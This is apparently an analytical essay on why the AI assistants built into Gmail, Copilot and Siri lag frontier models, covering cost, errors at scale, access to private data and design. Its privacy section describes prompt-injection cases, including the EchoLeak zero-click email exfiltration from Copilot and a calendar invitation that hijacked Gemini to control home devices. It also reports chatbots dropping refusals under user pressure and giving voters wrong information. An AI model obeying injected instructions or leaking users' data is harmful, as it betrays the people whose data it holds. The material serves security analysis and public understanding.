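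Copilot usually chooses the model for the user. Millward reports that 90% of Copilot queries in the quarter to September 2026 used Auto, the setting that makes this choice. Microsoft hasn't published how often Auto chooses each model, so the share of these queries answered by cheaper models could be large or small.

Millward adds that the limits Microsoft introduced in November for workers without a paid licence can vary during the day, which suggests that they depend partly on how busy the servers are. Apple also lists "system demand" among the things that can change its limits. At busy times, Microsoft may be short of chips, however much it is willing to spend.

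The limits also help to sell licences. A worker who reaches one sees when the feature will be available again and, in most organisations, an option to request a paid licence. Microsoft tells its resellers that these workers are strong candidates for a licence. The limits therefore aren't pure evidence of cost, because a company with plenty of cheap computing might set them anyway. A paid licence gives priority access to models, and Microsoft says it sets the limits on paid licences so that the vast majority of people never reach them.

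Microsoft has taken some of the most demanding tasks out of its flat price. Copilot Cowork, an agent for longer tasks, requires usage-based billing in "Copilot Credits". Microsoft also plans to turn on this billing by default for new small-business licences bought through resellers. Each user could spend up to 4,000 credits per month, a limit the reseller can lower to zero. At one cent per credit, the pay-as-you-go rate in 2025, 4,000 credits cost $40, more than the $30 list price of a full Copilot licence. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback*, reports that Microsoft has postponed the change twice, most recently to the first quarter of 2027.

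### How large the quality gap is

Allowances and credits show that cost affects how much people can use these assistants. It is harder to establish whether cost also makes the answers worse. The best evidence would be a test of a built-in assistant and a frontier model on the same tasks. The results Apple published when it introduced its new models are of little help, because they compare those models only with Apple's earlier ones. Human graders preferred the new standard server model on 64.7% of text prompts and its 2025 predecessor on 8.7%.

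Apple's 2025 results included competitors' models. The Decoder reported that Apple's server model was comparable to Meta's Llama 4 Scout but fell short of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was already a year old. Apple's server model was therefore more than a year behind the leading models in mid-2025.

According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, Apple distilled its new models from Google's Gemini models, which means it trained them on the outputs of stronger models. Viticci still places them "vastly behind" the frontier on benchmarks. That is a reviewer's summary, and benchmarks that are mostly maths and code are a poor guide to how well a model finds a date in an email.

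Even a large gap at Apple might have little to do with cost. Apple had no frontier model of its own to hold back, and its 2025 server model was weak even though it wasn't limited by a phone's memory. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company finds a frontier model too expensive to offer or is unable to build one.

Google and Microsoft make better test cases, because Google builds frontier models and Microsoft can buy them from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google brought Gemini 3 to Gmail in January 2026, less than two months after releasing the first Gemini 3 model. But "Gemini 3" covers both a large model and a fast, cheap one, and Google didn't specify which one writes the summaries in free accounts.

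### Falling prices, easy tasks and routing

Critics of the cost explanation point out that the price of a given level of model quality falls quickly. In March 2023 OpenAI charged developers $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4. By August 2024 it charged $2.50 for GPT-4o, a better model. At that pace, an answer that costs 2 cents today would cost 0.2 cents in about 16 months, and a free product could then offer what only paying experts had before. Free products would trail paid ones by a year or so, and the public would get today's best answers in 2028.

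This seems right for any fixed task. Once a cheap model can reliably find the plumber's date, the user doesn't need a better one. But falling prices don't close the gap, because the best models improve in the meantime and newer models often use more tokens per answer. At any given time, experts and free users will still be using different models. Lower prices haven't ended rationing either. Microsoft introduced its new limits in November 2026, and if the leak is accurate, Apple is about to cut its free allowance by 94%.

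Another objection is that most of what people do with mail doesn't need a frontier model. Apple's gradings offer some support for this. Its standard server model scored about 36% higher than its 2025 predecessor on overall satisfaction with text answers, while Cloud Pro, which Apple keeps for complex reasoning and multi-step tasks, scored only about 10% higher than the standard model.

The guide that warns developers against using the on-device model for maths and logic recommends it for summarising text and picking out details such as names, and finding the plumber's date is a task of that kind.

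This evidence is limited because Apple's graders judged general prompts and Cloud Pro may itself be well short of the frontier. An average can also hide rare failures. Someone who gets nineteen good summaries and then a badly wrong one may stop trusting the summaries, and a stronger model might have got that one right. Some mail tasks are also harder than they look. Comparing three plumbers' quotes, one with a call-out fee and one without VAT, requires doing arithmetic and noticing what is missing, the skills small models are worst at. So the objection holds for most requests, but not for some of those people would be most grateful to hand over.

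Routing is meant to deal with that mixture by sending only the hard requests to the expensive model. In the Gmail example, if one request in twenty goes to the 2-cent model and the rest go to the 0.2-cent one, the average answer costs 0.29 cents and the daily bill is $43.5 million. That is 45% more than using the cheap model for everything, but less than a sixth of what the expensive one would cost. A vendor that can tell hard requests from easy ones can therefore afford a frontier model for the hard ones, even at Gmail's scale.

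Easy and hard requests are difficult to tell apart. "When is the plumber coming?" is an easy question unless the email thread contains three changes of date and a cancellation. A router that sees only the question will probably choose the cheaper model. Microsoft reported that user satisfaction with Copilot rose by nearly 20% in the quarter when 90% of queries used Auto routing, so routing has evidently not ruined the product. But Copilot changed in many other ways over those months, and Microsoft didn't explain how it measures satisfaction. Mass products now route requests, but there is no public data on how often hard ones reach a strong model in either Copilot or Siri AI.

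Cost is an especially poor explanation for paid Copilot. A licence at $30 a month would cover 1,500 answers at 2 cents each, or about 70 per working day. If the customer had a 40% discount and Microsoft spent only half of the remaining $18 on computing, that would still cover about 20 a day. Long tasks can cost far more, but Microsoft has started to bill those separately. It could therefore afford a strong model for nearly every ordinary question from a licence holder, and workers can already pick an OpenAI or Anthropic model if their employer allows it. Yet slow uptake is best documented for paid Copilot. The cost of running good models may explain much of what free users of Gmail and Siri AI get, but it can't explain why about 97% of Microsoft's commercial seats still had no Copilot licence in January 2026.

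## The view that errors multiplied by billions of requests force caution

Another explanation would apply even if the best models cost nothing to run. Every model makes mistakes, and a product with billions of users will make some of them where a journalist can see them. According to this view, the assistants in everyday products arrived late and do little because the companies fear the consequences of errors. The argument has five steps:

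1. Every model gets some share of requests wrong, and nobody knows how to reduce that share to zero.
2. The number of errors grows with the number of requests. At Siri's 2.5 billion requests a day, one error in a thousand would mean 2.5 million errors a day.
3. Most errors do little harm, but the worst few become news stories or lawsuits.
4. An established company has more to lose from these than a newcomer, because customers may also lose trust in the product that contains the assistant.
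5. The established company therefore releases its assistant later, limits what it may do and makes its answers bland.

If an assistant made one error in every thousand requests, someone who made one request a day would see an error about once in three years. But if one in 100,000 errors were bad enough for a news story, Apple would have 25 possible stories a day. A company can therefore be right to worry about errors even when a user finds its assistant reliable.

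### Right once and right every time

The figure of one in a thousand is only an assumption, and real error rates are hard to find. The best-known measurement concerns the AI Overviews in Google Search, which share a name with the Gmail feature but answer from the web. The AI start-up Oumi tested them for the New York Times with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives the results: 85% correct in October 2025, and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, converts the remaining 9% into about 225 billion false summaries a year, based on 5 trillion searches. (Nine per cent of 5 trillion is 450 billion, so the figure only works if about half of all searches show an Overview.)

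That calculation multiplies the error rate for hard questions by the number of ordinary searches. SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one model had failed, and most people ask Google easier ones. Google also objects that the test itself contains mistakes, and Oumi used another AI model to check the answers. The true number of errors is probably much lower. But even a hundredth of the estimate would be about 6 million errors a day, so the second step of the argument doesn't depend on the exact rate.

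An average also doesn't show how often a model fails a question that it can answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a study by Google researchers, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The study then used the six runs to calculate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it were asked each of the four variants four times. The same five models averaged 86%.

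Small differences between models on a single try became large ones on the stricter measure, which required every answer to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure. The small, fast models that suit a mass product did worst. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 69% on a single try and 19% on the stricter measure. Gemini 3.6 Flash, another fast model, scored 45% on the stricter measure with plenty of reasoning but only 8% with the minimum, which is a problem for a product that has to answer immediately.

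These aren't error rates for everyday requests either, because the test included only questions that some model had failed. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which has little to do with finding a date in an email.

The study is more useful for showing how errors are distributed. A model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time if its errors were random. The best models managed 86% because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model failed every time and half to questions that it failed only sometimes. A company can discover that a model always fails a question by asking it once, but a model that fails one time in fifty will probably pass that test and later give the wrong answer to thousands of people.

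### Precautions and what they cost

A staged rollout can reveal such errors before they reach everyone. Suppose a fault appears once in a million requests. Testers who try 10,000 requests have about a 1% chance of seeing it. If Apple gave the assistant to 1% of its users, and they made 25 million requests a day, the fault would appear about 25 times on the first day without affecting the other 99%. Apple could then fix the fault or stop the release.

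A staged rollout catches errors only if somebody notices them. A summary with the wrong date looks like one with the right date, and Apple has promised not to look at the data behind it. The first users may also behave differently from later ones, who include people trying to make the assistant say something ridiculous. Companies also stage rollouts of software without AI, so the practice is weak evidence that they are especially afraid of AI errors.

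Warnings and beta labels are an easier precaution. Google puts a notice under its AI answers in Search that they may include mistakes. The notice doesn't prevent errors, but leaves some of the checking to users. In Oumi's February test, the pages that Google linked to did not fully support 56% of the correct answers, up from 37% in October, so users often can't fully check even a correct answer from the links.

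Companies can also require the user to confirm an action. In Gmail's Suggested Replies, for example, a bad reply is only a draft that the user can delete. But checking takes time. If an assistant asks for permission at every step of a five-step errand, the user might be quicker doing the errand alone.

The strictest precaution is to give no answer. Google has said it aims not to show AI Overviews for hard news, and that it has added restrictions for health. Vague answers also reduce the risk of error. A summary such as "The thread discusses the timing of a visit" can't give the wrong time for a plumber's visit, but it doesn't help someone who needs to be home for it. It is unknown how much of the assistants' blandness comes from caution, because weak models also write bland summaries.

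### What happened after the mistakes

Google released AI Overviews in Search to everyone in the United States in May 2024. Within days, people were sharing answers that recommended eating rocks and using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Google's account of the episode, *AI Overviews*, traces the advice about rocks to a satirical article that a geological software company had republished, and answers like the one about glue to jokes on discussion forums. It adds that many other screenshots were fake.

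Google had already tested AI Overviews on typical queries, deliberate attacks and a share of live searches. But almost nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, so a test on ordinary searches was unlikely to include the question. Google made more than a dozen changes, such as limiting satire and forum posts as sources and showing fewer Overviews for nonsensical questions. It also reported finding harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an Overview. At a billion such queries a day, that could still mean up to about 140 cases daily.

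The repairs were not complete by 12 June, when Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, described glue on pizza as a persistent recommendation. Google nevertheless kept and expanded the feature, which had more than 2 billion monthly users by July 2025.

Apple retreated further. Its notification summaries used AI to shorten alerts from phone apps. In December 2024, a summary of BBC alerts falsely told some readers that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Another turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, into "Netanyahu arrested". The BBC complained that month, but according to its article *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple replied only in January, when it promised to make clearer that AI had written the summaries.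 After more criticism, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps.

Apple kept the summaries for other apps and put them in italics. Silicon Republic reported that the news summaries would return with a warning that they were a beta feature, and that users would be able to turn off summaries for individual apps from the lock screen. The news summaries came back in September 2025 with iOS 26. They were optional and carried a warning that a summary may change the meaning of a headline.

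The summaries caused so much trouble mainly because they appeared under the logos of news organisations, which had good reason to complain and a large audience when they did. The number of users mattered less, since the summaries were optional and worked only on the latest iPhones, so most iPhone owners couldn't get them. The programmer Willison (2024) understood that Apple's 3-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries on the phone, and concluded that it is irresponsible to let a language model summarise headlines without human review. Apple could hardly have provided that review for alerts on millions of private phones. A better model would have made fewer errors, so the episode also supports the view that mass products suffer from weak models.

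In October 2026, the consultancy Dewey Digital tested how seven AI products answer voters' questions, in work commissioned by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. It asked common questions about 63 close election races, using wording from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

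Copilot's answers to the voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in four, compared with one in three for Anthropic's Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Across the whole sample, which also included questions about candidates, Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors. The other five products, three of them Google's, produced the rest.

The broadcaster NPR brought the story to a national audience on 2 November, the day before the election, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Microsoft replied that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections, according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the NPR story. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because the testers had partly used its developer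 interface. The non-profit said it had compared the two routes and found similar answers.

These results don't fit the errors-at-scale argument well. Wrong answers about voting do obvious harm, so a cautious company's assistant should send people to their election office. Microsoft has far more to lose than most newcomers, yet Copilot gave wrong answers more often than ChatGPT did. Bot Mutiny adds that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had published policies for the midterm elections and Microsoft had not. The test doesn't show how accurate Copilot is with a worker's own mail, but it shows that a large installed base doesn't guarantee caution.

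Refusals also have drawbacks, and chatbots don't always stick to them. When the testers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. In a separate small test for the NPR story, five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates in New York. After a few more prompts, including a claim that the user was in a hurry, all but Google's Gemini gave lists of candidates to consider. Gemini's consistency fits the view that established companies are cautious, but one of the four chatbots that gave lists was from Meta, which is just as established.

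### Who loses from an error

The benefits of an assistant also grow with the number of users. If p is the share of answers that are wrong, b the value of a right answer and c the harm from a wrong one, then N requests produce a total benefit of

N × [(1 − p) × b − p × c].

The number of requests changes the size of the total effect, but it can't turn a gain into a loss. With one error in a thousand, the assistant does more harm than good only if a wrong answer does more than 999 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Two and a half million errors a day therefore aren't a reason for delay by themselves, because they come with almost 2.5 billion correct answers.

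A loss to the company itself could justify delay, if that loss is larger for an established company. Suppose two companies have the same model with the same error rate, and an assistant would bring each of them $1 billion a year, but a scandal would cost either one 2% of a year's sales. A company with sales of $100 billion would lose $2 billion in a scandal, so it should wait if the chance of one is above 50%. A newcomer with sales of $1 billion would lose only $20 million, so it should release the assistant even if a scandal is certain.

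Google reasoned this way at first. In December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because of the risk to its reputation. In February 2023, an advertisement for Bard, Google's first chatbot, contained an error about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. This is the clearest case of a trivial mistake costing an established company heavily, although investors may have been reacting as much to the fear that Google was behind as to the error.

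Later errors seem to have cost Google much less. In the quarter that included the advice about glue, its revenue from Search was about 14% higher than a year earlier, which doesn't suggest that embarrassing answers drive away a large company's customers. The increase doesn't show that people still trusted the answers, because the revenue comes from advertisers and most people had no other search engine they wanted to use.

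Lawsuits are a more lasting risk. In June 2026 a Munich court ruled that AI Overviews are Google's own words and that the company is liable for false claims in them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). The Overviews had falsely linked two publishers to scams (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Google said it would appeal. In July a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a defamation suit over false accusations of sexual assault that he says came from Bard. The judge relied on ordinary defamation law at this stage and left the new questions about AI for later (Claims Journal, 2026, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*).

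This risk may not be worse for established companies. Stanciuc points out that if the Munich ruling stands, its reasoning could apply to every company that offers AI answers. A rich company is a more attractive target for lawsuits, but it can also pay damages that would ruin a start-up.

OpenAI is a difficult case for the argument because it releases products quickly to a public of similar size. ChatGPT already had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Its mistakes also make headlines. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) covers a review of 3,000 voter guides written by several chatbots, but its headline names only ChatGPT.

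Defenders of the argument can reply that OpenAI had no older product to protect when it started, and that people who open ChatGPT have chosen to ask an AI. Someone who gets a false summary in Gmail may not have wanted one, and may trust Gmail less afterwards. That difference is real, but it has more to do with where the answer appears and whether the user asked for it than with the number of users. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI still moves fast now that ChatGPT is itself a very valuable product with a reputation to lose.

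Google is a counterexample to this view, an established company that put AI answers in front of billions of people and kept them there after public embarrassment. The best defence of the view is that waiting had become more dangerous than making mistakes. Google opened Bard to the public about three months after Dean's warning, because ChatGPT threatened its search business. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* argues that Google will pause or reverse course only if doing so benefits Google. If competition overrode Google's caution, caution should last longest where competition is weakest. People rarely change their email address because another provider has a better assistant, so Google has less reason to hurry in Gmail than in Search. But weak competition would also let a company neglect its assistant, and outsiders would struggle to tell that neglect from caution.

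The argument is weakest for paid Copilot. Microsoft put it on general sale less than eight months after announcing it, and sold it to employers whose staff can check a draft before sending it. Mistakes may well have put some buyers off, but they would have done so even if Copilot had far fewer customers.

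## The view that access to private data slows vendors down

An AI assistant is far more useful when it can read its owner's mail and files and act on them. With that access, it can say when the plumber is coming, but it can also give away the owner's bank statements, even if it makes no ordinary mistakes. According to this explanation, Google, Microsoft and Apple could offer more capable assistants but hold them back until the access is safe, or their customers refuse to switch them on.

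Google uses access to private data as a selling point for its assistant. *Spend less time prompting* (Curtis, 2026), a Google marketing post, describes a layer called Workspace Intelligence that gathers background from a company's mail, files and chats, so that workers no longer have to explain their projects in every prompt. Gathering more data should improve the assistant's drafts, but it also increases the amount an intruder could obtain.

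### Instructions from strangers

Older software usually keeps instructions separate from content, so a mail program displays a message without carrying out any commands in it. A language model has no such barrier, only a trained tendency to follow some parts of its input and ignore others. This is why prompt injection, in which a command is hidden in an email or web page, can work. A mail assistant is especially exposed because anyone who knows the user's address can send it text.

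Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* for the combination that makes these attacks serious: access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. An assistant that reads email has the first two as soon as someone turns it on, and it gains the third when it can send a reply or fetch something from the web.

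Taking away any one of the three would stop the theft, but useful tasks often need them all. Suppose a plumber emails to ask for the code to the front gate. The owner would want the assistant to find the code in an old email and send it to the plumber. If a burglar emails to ask for the code, the assistant should do nothing. Both emails come from outsiders and ask the assistant to look up private information and send it to them, and the assistant has to use the text to tell the two requests apart.

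Filters help less against prompt injection than against ordinary errors, because an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and advised companies to limit the damage a hijacked system could do.

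The best-known case in a built-in assistant is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim reported to Microsoft in January 2025. In their case study *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral found that someone outside the company could extract data by sending a single email, and that the attack evaded Microsoft's classifier for catching hidden instructions. The victim didn't have to click on anything. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

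TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited it. The fix still came about four months after the flaw was reported, in a product whose main selling point is that it can read a company's documents.

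Google had a similar problem. In August 2025, researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the company SafeBreach showed that text in a calendar invitation could make Gemini operate the lights and shutters in a real flat. The harm came from Gemini's ability to control devices rather than its ability to read data. The researchers had told Google in February, and Google added several defences before they published.

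Google's June 2025 description of its defences against prompt injection lists classifiers, the removal of suspicious links and a request for confirmation before risky actions. Curtis's September 2026 post doesn't mention prompt injection. It stresses the user's existing permissions and administrators' ability to exclude Gmail or Drive from Gemini's searches or encrypt the most confidential files so that no AI system can read them. Those controls reduce the data an attacker could reach, but also the data the assistant can use.

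Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) cites research in which attackers hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos and to alter files, and warns that such risks are growing quickly in frequency and scope. Apple was using this to argue against giving other companies' assistants access to the iPhone, but the warning also applies to Siri AI, because it too reads messages from strangers and acts in apps.

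This evidence doesn't show that prompt injection slowed Microsoft down. Microsoft had been selling Copilot for 19 months when EchoLeak became public, and it kept selling it afterwards. The risk of prompt injection may well explain why Gmail's Suggested Replies waits for the user to press "send", but concern about ordinary wrong answers would lead to the same design.

### Files that too many people could open

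Employers had a more immediate problem that involved no attacker. In many companies, workers had permission to open far more files than anyone intended, and Copilot could search them all. Most of these files are in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing documents at work. Suppose someone in the personnel department saved a salary spreadsheet there years ago and shared it with "everyone" because that was quicker than listing individual colleagues. This did no harm while nobody else knew the file existed. But when a worker asks Copilot what managers earn, it finds the spreadsheet and gives the salaries, citing the file.

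Security people call this oversharing. Copilot hasn't broken any rule in this example, so Microsoft can't fix the problem with a patch. The company using Copilot has to work out who should see what, across perhaps millions of files, many of them created by people who have since left. Semantic search makes this more urgent, because a curious worker can find a file without guessing its name or even the words in it.

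Redmond (2026) writes in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* that customers were unprepared when Microsoft announced Copilot. Old files had piled up, nobody managed the permissions, and security depended on files being hard to find. Redmond adds that administrators now have a range of tools for the clean-up, and recommends tightening access to files and keeping the most sensitive ones away from AI.

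It is harder to say how much this delayed Copilot. CoreView reported the largest figure in July 2026, announcing that 66% of enterprises had delayed or cancelled a Copilot deployment over fears that it could expose confidential SharePoint files. The sample was 279 people who make decisions about Microsoft 365 (Mitchell, 2026, *Two-thirds of firms delay Copilot over SharePoint risks*). Senior executives were the most likely to have ordered a delay, at about three-quarters, compared with 60% of managers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*.

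CoreView sells software for managing Microsoft 365, so it benefits when companies worry about their permissions. "Delayed or cancelled" also puts a two-week pause in the same category as a permanent refusal. More informatively, the survey found that 48% of organisations delaying Copilot were highly concerned about anonymous links, which open a file for anyone who has the link, compared with 14% of those that had already deployed it. Companies that worry more do seem more likely to delay, although those that went ahead may have stopped worrying because they had fixed their links first.

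Eight days after CoreView's announcement, Microsoft reported its jump to 30 million paid seats. Both figures can be right, because a company can buy licences but wait to hand them out until the clean-up is done. If companies are doing this, oversharing would reduce use without lowering the seat count. Microsoft's claim that customers now reach high usage much sooner after buying suggests that the clean-up had become less of an obstacle by 2026, at least for customers that reach high usage.

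Gartner, a research firm that doesn't sell a clean-up tool, found the same problem earlier. Its report *The State of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) found that security work took more effort than companies had expected. In a survey from about the same time, Gartner analysts Goss, Cain and Roth found that 60% of respondents were running pilots and only 6% had finished one and were moving to a large deployment. They write that oversharing and security concerns significantly affected deployments. But they also report that 72% of respondents said employees struggled to fit Copilot into their daily routines, and 57% said engagement declined quickly. A company with those results has reason to keep its deployment small even if its permissions are set correctly.

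According to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization*, the security company Concentric AI found that Copilot had accessed nearly three million confidential records per organisation in the first half of 2025. That total includes legitimate use, such as a payroll clerk asking Copilot to summarise the payroll, which can add thousands of records. Because the figure doesn't separate such use from cases in which a worker saw something meant for other people, it isn't evidence of oversharing.

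### Why European iPhones don't have Siri AI

The clearest case of a vendor citing privacy to withhold an assistant is Apple, which does not offer Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the European Union. The dispute is over the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which is a competition law, not a privacy law. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies whose platforms other businesses depend on. A gatekeeper that runs an operating system must give other companies' products access to the same features its own products use. If Siri AI can search a person's messages and act in their apps, a competing assistant must be able to do the same.

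Apple says the European Commission, which enforces the law, interprets this in an extreme way. Apple says it would have to let any assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps without the user's continuing oversight. It proposed a "Trusted System Agent", an intermediary through which other assistants would safely reach the same features. Siri AI would launch first, and Apple would phase in the intermediary over 18 months. Apple says the Commission rejected this and every other proposal.

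The European Commission gives a different account in its *EU Citizens Q&A*, which states that nothing in the DMA prevents Apple from launching new products in the EU, that competitors' access would require the user's consent, and that Apple offered no concrete plan beyond an exemption of 18 months or more. The Commission argues that such an exemption could have entrenched Siri before competitors had a chance to compete. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called EU law "non-negotiable" and compared Apple's request to asking a police officer for an exemption from the speed limit.

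Apple and the Commission both describe a period of about 18 months in which Siri AI would have been on European iPhones without equal access for its competitors. They disagree about whether that period was a safety measure or a commercial advantage, and about how far Apple had worked out the intermediary. A Commission official said that Apple had described only a general concept, according to MacRumors' *Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU Over Siri AI Launch* (2026). Apple's claim that it would have to open the phone "without the essential protections" is also disputable, since the Commission says gatekeepers may take protective measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate.

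Launching anyway would have risked a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover for a first infringement. For Apple, that would be about $42 billion, based on its sales in the year to September 2025.

Apple does offer Siri AI on Macs in the EU. A Mac holds the same messages and photos, and Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* points out that it is a more open system, on which people already run software from other companies. The legal difference is that the gatekeeper rules don't cover the Mac's operating system, as Lefebvre (2026) explains in *Siri AI en Europe*. Apple therefore withholds Siri AI where it would have to share access to private data with other assistants, rather than where the data is most sensitive. This is equally consistent with a sincere fear of what those assistants might do with the data and a wish to protect Siri's advantage over them.

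Google, by contrast, already offers Gemini on Android phones in the EU. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what access other assistants should get to Android. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, gave 27 July as the expected date for a binding decision. Europeans could use Gemini while Google and the Commission argued about the details, which weakens Apple's argument that it had to keep Siri AI off the market in the meantime.

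Apple has also backed down before. In 2025 it withheld Live Translation, a feature of its AirPods earphones, from European users, blamed the DMA and called for the law's repeal (Fortune, 2025). Those users got the feature a few months later with iOS 26.2, according to BGR's *iOS 26.2 Is Now Available*. Siri AI may take longer. Pixel Envy cites a French report in which Apple said none of its engineers were working on opening it to competitors.

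The exclusion removes a large and wealthy market from any future count of Siri AI users. It does not affect use in the United States or use of Copilot.

### Default settings and lawsuits

A company can ask people to switch an assistant on, or it can switch the assistant on itself and treat silence as consent. This choice greatly affects how many people the assistant reaches. If one person in ten ever changes the setting, a feature reaches 90% of users when it is on by default and 10% when it is off, even if people like it equally in both cases.

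Gmail's "smart features" setting lets Google use the content of mail for tools such as summaries. According to Google's help pages, it is off by default in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Japan. The default has probably had little effect on overall uptake so far. Free personal accounts in those countries don't get the AI features anyway, so it mainly affects paying customers.

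Thomas Thele, a Gmail user, sued Google in California in November 2025, alleging that it had turned on Gemini by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet the month before without asking. According to the National Law Review, he also alleged that the setting still read "When you turn this setting on, you agree", although Google had already turned it on.

A federal judge dismissed the case on 7 July 2026. The lawyer Wen, whose firm defends companies in such cases, explains that the plaintiffs hadn't shown the concrete harm that federal courts require, because they had described what Gemini could have read but not what it did read. The judge added that the plaintiffs could remove any future risk by switching the feature off. Citizen Digital's *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* reports that they had 21 days to file an amended complaint.

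The ruling leaves open whether the default was lawful, but it makes such cases hard to bring, because users usually can't see which old emails a model has processed. Consent is also more complicated for mail than for most data, since other people wrote much of what is in a mailbox. The plumber never agreed to let Gemini read his emails, and he can't switch it off in his customer's account.

Even successful lawsuits have cost the largest companies little. In January 2025 Apple agreed to pay $95 million, less than half a day's profit, over claims that the old Siri had recorded private conversations after activating by accident. Apple did not admit wrongdoing.

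### Whether privacy is the real reason

People have trusted these companies with their mail for decades, so they probably wouldn't object to an assistant reading it. When Gmail passed a billion users in 2016, Google was still scanning personal mail to choose advertisements, and it didn't announce that it would stop until 2017. People who accepted that scanning have little reason to object to an assistant summarizing their mail. *Google Addresses Privacy Concerns Around Gemini in Gmail* (Shein, Underhill and Abdullahi, 2026) also reports that Google says it doesn't train Gemini on Gmail data.

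That is a good argument against the idea that users fear the vendor. It is a weaker answer to prompt injection, because people who trust Google to store their mail don't necessarily trust everyone who sends it. It also doesn't address oversharing, because an employer that trusts Microsoft to store its salary spreadsheet hasn't agreed to let all its staff read it.

A harsher objection is that privacy is a respectable excuse. A company with a weak assistant would rather talk about protecting its users than admit the weakness, and an IT manager who thinks Copilot isn't worth $30 a month can avoid an argument by citing security. CoreView's survey can't rule this out, because it relies on people's own explanations of their decisions. Apple's position in Europe raises the same suspicion, but the quality of Siri AI can't be the whole reason for it, because Apple was willing to release it on European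 Macs.

Release dates are the best evidence on whether access to private data slowed the vendors down. Google let Bard search a user's Gmail in September 2023, six months after opening the chatbot to the public. Microsoft's Copilot could read a company's mail and files from its first day on general sale in November 2023. Both companies gave their assistants private data before they had dependable defences against prompt injection, and left employers to deal with the permissions. They have been slower to let the assistants act without supervision. Microsoft's Autopilot reached its first early-access customers only in November 2026. Security is one plausible reason, but until recently models were also too unreliable at long tasks for people to want them managing a mailbox unsupervised.

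## The view that the design is at fault, not the model

An assistant can have a capable model and full access to a person's mail and still be more trouble than it is worth. *AI Horseless Carriages* (Koomen, 2025) makes this case against Gmail's drafting tool, Help Me Write. Pete Koomen, a programmer and partner at the start-up investor Y Combinator, found the tool's drafts useless even though it ran on Gemini, Google's flagship model. He blamed the software around the model, and suspected that many people who had tried the tool wrongly concluded that AI couldn't write a good email yet.

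### A 28-word request for a 16-word email

Koomen asked Gmail to draft an email telling his boss, Garry, that his daughter had the flu and he wouldn't be in that day. The draft was correct but wordy, and so formal that he thought Garry might mistake it for a phishing attack. Koomen would have written a single line, shorter than his request to Gmail, so asking for help took longer than writing the email himself would have.

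Adding instructions to the request improves the tone. Koomen asked for one friendly line without "Best Regards" at the end, but he would have had to type those instructions again for the next email. Such instructions belong in the system prompt. Google writes Gmail's system prompt, keeps it secret and uses the same one for everyone. Koomen guessed from the drafts that it specified a formal, businesslike tone. His main objection was that he couldn't change it.

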